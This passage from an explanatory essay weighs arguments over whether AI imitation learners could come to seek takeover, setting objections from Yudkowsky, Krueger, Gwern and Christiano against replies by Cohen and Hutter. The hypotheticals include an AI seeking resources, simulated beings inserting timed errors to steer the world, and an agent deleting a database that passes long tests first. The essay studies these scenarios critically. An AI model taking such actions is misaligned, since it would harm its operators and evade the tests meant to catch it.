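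The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky makes two arguments based on the abilities that prediction requires. The first is that a good predictor has to decide what to think about, and whatever makes those decisions might seek more resources in order to predict better. Cohen and Hutter answer that the decision-maker's choices have only ever affected the computation it is part of, so the simplest model of their effects doesn't include the outside world. The second argument is that a model able to simulate a person planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter accept that it might, but point out that something would still have to carry out the simulated plan, for example by sending emails and moving money.

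The other three concern what an imitator might mistake its data for:

- David Krueger's argument is that "achieve X in the best possible way" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a person would", so an imitator might learn the first. Cohen and Hutter reply that nobody has ever acted optimally in that sense, and an advanced imitator would notice the difference.
- In Gwern Branwen's story, a model comes to treat its own text as a tale about a superintelligence and continues the plot. They answer that the human author it imitates doesn't know how to take over the world, so the text wouldn't contain a plan that works.
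- Christiano's argument is that a predictor might explain its data as the output of simulated beings who insert well-timed errors to influence our world. Cohen and Hutter think a predictor would prefer a simpler explanation that leaves the beings out.

These replies make it less plausible that an imitator would come to seek a takeover, but they don't give the chance of disaster at each step. An agent with a one-in-a-million chance of deleting the database at each step has a 99 percent chance of passing a 10,000-step test without deleting it. It would be easy to tell apart from the engineer, but only after the deletion. The replies are also much stronger arguments against extinction than against smaller disasters. A human author can't write a working plan to take over the world, but almost any engineer could write a believable story in which someone deletes a database, and an agent with a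 command line could carry out the deletion.

Extinction would also take many actions that no person would choose, which supports Cohen and Hutter. If a takeover needed 100 such actions and the imitator gave each a probability of one in a thousand, the whole sequence would have a probability of $10^{-300}$. That calculation fails if the first few actions make the rest likely, as the first few silences did in the teacher experiment by Cohen and colleagues. If entering some harmful pattern took 20 nats in total, an ordinary imitator would have about a two in a billion chance of starting it at each opportunity, or 0.2 percent over a million opportunities. Nobody has measured how many nats a harmful pattern takes, and the number may be far higher than for silence.

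Critics also object to inferring what people would do from what they have done. No one has taken control of humanity because no one has been able to, so history is little evidence of what people would do if they could. An imitator that runs in thousands of copies, much faster than a person, may have opportunities that none of its demonstrators had. Defenders answer that most people gain wealth and power gradually and stop seeking more well before that point, and that a faithful imitator would do the same. The two sides disagree partly about how many people want great power, and recordings of ordinary work won't settle that question.

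A further doubt concerns long runs in particular. Over months, an engineer learns the system she looks after and changes how she works. The forum post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* argues that a model can't acquire this ability by imitation. One reader replied that a model can leave notes for itself, such as where to look first when a similar bug comes up, and so learn a good deal within a long context. If notes aren't enough, a developer may let the agent keep training towards some other objective while it works, but Cohen and Hutter's argument then no longer applies to the agent. A program that learned Pac-Man from players who spared the ghosts would soon stop sparing them if it continued to train for the highest score. Cohen and Hutter regard agents trained to plan for long-term reward as a serious danger, and they recommend that regulators treat such agents differently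 from imitators.

Some researchers who want to make AI safe through imitation accept that faithful imitation over long periods is still an unsolved problem. According to *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, one such proposal, the biggest obstacle is ensuring that the model has to predict only the person, with everything relevant about the outside world supplied as input. This requires a very carefully constructed training environment, and the proposal leaves open how difficult that would be to achieve. The logs of a production system fall far short of this, since they lack colleagues' messages and server faults that nobody recorded.
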